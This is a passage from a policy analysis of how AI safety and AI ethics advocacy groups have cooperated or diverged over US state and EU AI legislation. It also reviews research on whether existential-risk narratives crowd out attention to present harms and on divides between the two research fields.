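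| Discrimination bills in Colorado and California | Use-based | Discrimination, automated dismissal | Legislators, civil-rights groups, unions | Ethics groups, though EFF opposed AB 2930 | Safety groups | Colorado replaced its law; AB 2930 died; Newsom signed SB 947 |
| California's frontier AI report | Advice, mainly on disclosure | Both camps' harms, unranked | Three scholars | Both camps praised the draft | Neither camp | Wiener built SB 53 on it |
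| SB 53 | Model-based | Catastrophe | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Privacy, labour and child-protection groups | AI Now, DAIR, EFF | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act and Illinois law | Model-based | Catastrophe | Legislators, with the Secure AI Project in Illinois | Parents and unions in New York | AI Now, DAIR and EFF, as far as the records show | Hochul signed a weaker text; Illinois added audits |
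| Chatbot bills | Use-based | Self-harm, sexual content, manipulation of children | Child-protection groups | Encode and some privacy groups; EFF opposed age checks | Most other safety groups | Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 |
| Federal preemption | Limits on state laws | Whatever the state laws cover | Public-interest allies, later ARI | Both camps, mostly in separate letters | DAIR and EFF signed neither 2026 letter | Congress has passed nothing |

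### Five explanations

Whether a law regulates AI models or their uses predicts the safety groups' behaviour quite well. They were largely absent from all three fights over use-based rules, most clearly the one over biometric surveillance. The distinction predicts the ethics groups' behaviour poorly. Eight digital-rights groups asked for duties on developers of general-purpose AI in 2022, and AI Now and DAIR did the same in 2023, so they did not object to model-based rules as such. Yet neither AI Now nor DAIR registered a position on SB 1047, which was also model-based.

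Whether a text ranks harms seems to matter more to the ethics groups. The 2022 letter called for a general duty covering all harms, and California's report did not rank them. When the drafters of the EU code made testing compulsory for some risks and optional for others, 16 organisations protested within weeks. SB 53 is evidence against this explanation, because seven ethics and privacy groups backed it even though it covers only catastrophes. The difference may be whether leaving a harm out of a text makes it less likely to be addressed. Under the EU code, companies might not test for the optional risks at all. Campaigners against biased hiring lost nothing when SB 53 left it out, since they could pursue it in another bill.

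A shared opponent does most to align groups when it threatens all their laws at once, as the Great American AI Act did in June 2026. A shared opponent can also give an ally a reason to back a safety bill. In a California Senate press release for SB 1047, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action attacked Big Tech's "outsized influence and unchecked power" and called for the public to decide how technology benefits society. But SB 1047 and AB 2930 faced many of the same business lobbies in the same session, and their supporters barely overlapped. Companies also sometimes support these bills, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Illinois law and Microsoft did with an early version of AB 2930.

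Distrust over money and ideology caused the dispute over the Washington fellows, and the sponsors of SB 1047 seem to have known it could lose them support. Nathan Calvin, then at the CAIS Action Fund, told KQED that people could back the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible, and cited the risk of hackers taking down infrastructure instead. Yet Gebru and Hendrycks signed the same brief on general-purpose AI in April 2023, when the public quarrel was at its worst. Distrust probably matters less when groups sign a document than when they sponsor a bill together, because sponsors share strategy and credit for months.

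Specialisation and scarce staff are probably the strongest explanation. The discrimination bills support it, because the absence there was mutual. Encode fits less well, since it worked on frontier models, chatbots and preemption but, as far as the registers show, not on AB 2930 or SB 947.

These explanations can work together. If most groups stick to their own subject, they will usually stay out of each other's fights. A threat to all their laws can still lead them to sign at least one joint letter. A ranking of harms can also prompt criticism from a group that would otherwise have stayed out.

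### Opposition, indifference and absence

Much of the evidence for a split is that one side's groups are missing from the registers and letters on a bill, which is easy to mistake for opposition. No register or letter in these ten cases shows a safety group opposing a law on present harms. On the ethics side, EFF came closest to opposing a safety bill, SB 1047, but it opposed AB 2930, a bill on present harms, as well.

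Indifference is harder to establish because it depends on what people care about. The best evidence is someone openly ranking the harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". FLI's staff had written that year that both kinds of harm mattered, so one interview doesn't establish the institute's view. Still, his answer makes it harder to explain FLI's silence on the EU's surveillance bans by lack of expertise alone.

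A group's absence from a single list is very weak evidence of its views, since FLI and EFF are each missing from a register for a bill they supported. Absence from every list on a subject for several years is stronger evidence, but the group could still be busy rather than indifferent. Researchers would need to know which groups the organisers had asked to sign and which had refused to distinguish between the two.

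### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think safety groups can damage the ethics groups' causes without opposing any bill. Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,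 how likely the outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. "Weak" marks results that chance could easily explain after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
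| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (weak) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (weak) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 (weak) | +0.07 (weak) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. If they had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings in the last three rows should have fallen. The only fall was in the second experiment. It did not recur in the larger third one, where participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they had read.

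Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence about what people think after reading a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. Survey respondents can say they worry about everything at once, while a committee chair has limited hearings and staff. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, and few others have. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

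Policy documents are rough evidence of policymakers' priorities. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by AI committees in 18 US states, nearly all of them published in 2023 or later. Of these reports, 61% mentioned discrimination and 50% mentioned unequal performance across groups. Only 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own. The extinction warnings of 2023 evidently did not dominate these committees' agendas. But the sample does not include California's 2025 report on frontier AI, and a committee can discuss discrimination at length without any law following.

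The federal evidence is less clear. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents, including bills that never passed. Security, robustness and governance risks came up more often than most socioeconomic and environmental ones. That is closer to what the critics would expect, but the federal government has its own reasons to care about security. The study also leaves out most general laws, such as civil-rights statutes, which already address some of the harms that worry ethics groups.

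News coverage doesn't show existential risk pushing out other subjects either. According to *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), 52.2% of the European articles it sampled covered societal risks and 9.0% covered existential ones, and no region gave existential risks a larger share. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Talk of extinction might well have taken over the debate in Sweden, because Tegmark is a prominent voice there.

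Distraction could still have mattered in a particular legislature at a particular moment. AB 2930 stalled in the same week that the Assembly passed SB 1047, but it also faced heavy business opposition, which is a more obvious reason for its failure.

Safety campaigners also have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that people worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. If campaigners focus on these topics, ethics groups may have less reason to fear that talk of extinction will distract from present harms, but more reason to fear that safety campaigners are using their issues.

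### How far apart the researchers are

Campaigners get some of their evidence and staff from research, so a divide between researchers could help explain the one between campaigners. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. Chains of co-authors linked 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

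The gap is real but modest. Roytburg and Miller also stress how much the connection between the fields depends on a few authors, since 58.0% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1%. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration has little to do with the divide. Their keyword method also classed 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, which is evidence against two sealed communities. They left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, and co-authorship data don't capture people who only read and learn from each other's work.

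In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined whether ethics and safety papers engage with the other field's arguments. They classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged. Of the rest, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 confronted the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to try to connect the two fields' concerns (2.14% against 1.19%).

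The confrontation figures amount to roughly 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. A language model sorted the papers, and the two researchers' own first judgements agreed with it only moderately. The researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the label would also fit a paper on loan approvals that had no reason to mention loss of control. As with the registers, silence doesn't show that anyone refused to take part.

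Silva and Oduro covered far more papers, 69,290 from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of all papers, so the growth in safety research did not reduce their overall share. Their share did fall to 4.2% at the mainstream conferences, where most safety papers appear.

Silva and Oduro found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from how they defined their categories, since they classed most work on social bias as ethics and did not count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people. Even so, surprisingly few safety papers focused on catastrophic risk. Only 28 of 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

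The finding on race is harder to attribute to definitions. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that toxicity filters, which are meant to make AI safer, harmed speakers of African American English.

These three studies make it plausible that safety and ethics campaigners would bring different evidence to a hearing. But none of them follows lobbying coalitions, so they can't explain why the two groups sometimes sign the same letter.

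### Whether the camps should join forces

Roytburg and Miller want the ethics and safety fields to share conferences, tests and methods. A joint test might require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Safety researchers' tools for examining a model's inner workings could help auditors find bias. Ethics researchers could contribute methods for consulting the people a system affects, which would help decide whose values a model should follow.

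An essay in Time applies similar reasoning to regulation. Audits have already exposed bias in face recognition, and they might also catch an AI system escaping human control. That is a good reason to build up a profession of AI auditors. But the audits in the Illinois law check only whether a company follows its plans for catastrophic risk, so an ethics group could help win them without gaining anything for people rejected by a biased hiring tool.

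Others doubt that the two kinds of harm can be separated. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* proposes working on present problems to prevent later disasters, and points out that a flawed AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions without being superintelligent. Safety groups can accept that example and still say that controlling a highly capable system requires separate work.

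Silva and Oduro think the disagreement is more than a failure to cooperate. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. In their view, whether people call a harm a catastrophe or mere bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. Joining the safety movement on its own terms would leave that definition in place.

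Company safety frameworks are a concrete example of a narrow definition of safety. Most specify when a company must act on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not on discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks for catastrophic risk, so an ethics group that backs such a law may be helping to write the narrow definition into it. A supporter could answer that SB 53 doesn't prevent a separate law on discrimination, but this is less convincing because California has not passed the discrimination bill AB 2930 or its successor.

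AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions on superintelligence get in the way of governing AI effectively. Ethics and safety groups could therefore support the same rules for developers even if they disagree about extinction risk.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend that researchers work together on shared problems, such as the lack of transparency, without having to reconcile their worldviews, and they see some value in separate lines of inquiry. They warn that people can cite the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own work. New York's campaign for the RAISE Act shows how easily this could happen in politics. Supporters presented the bill to parents as protection for their children, but the law Hochul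 signed covers only catastrophes.
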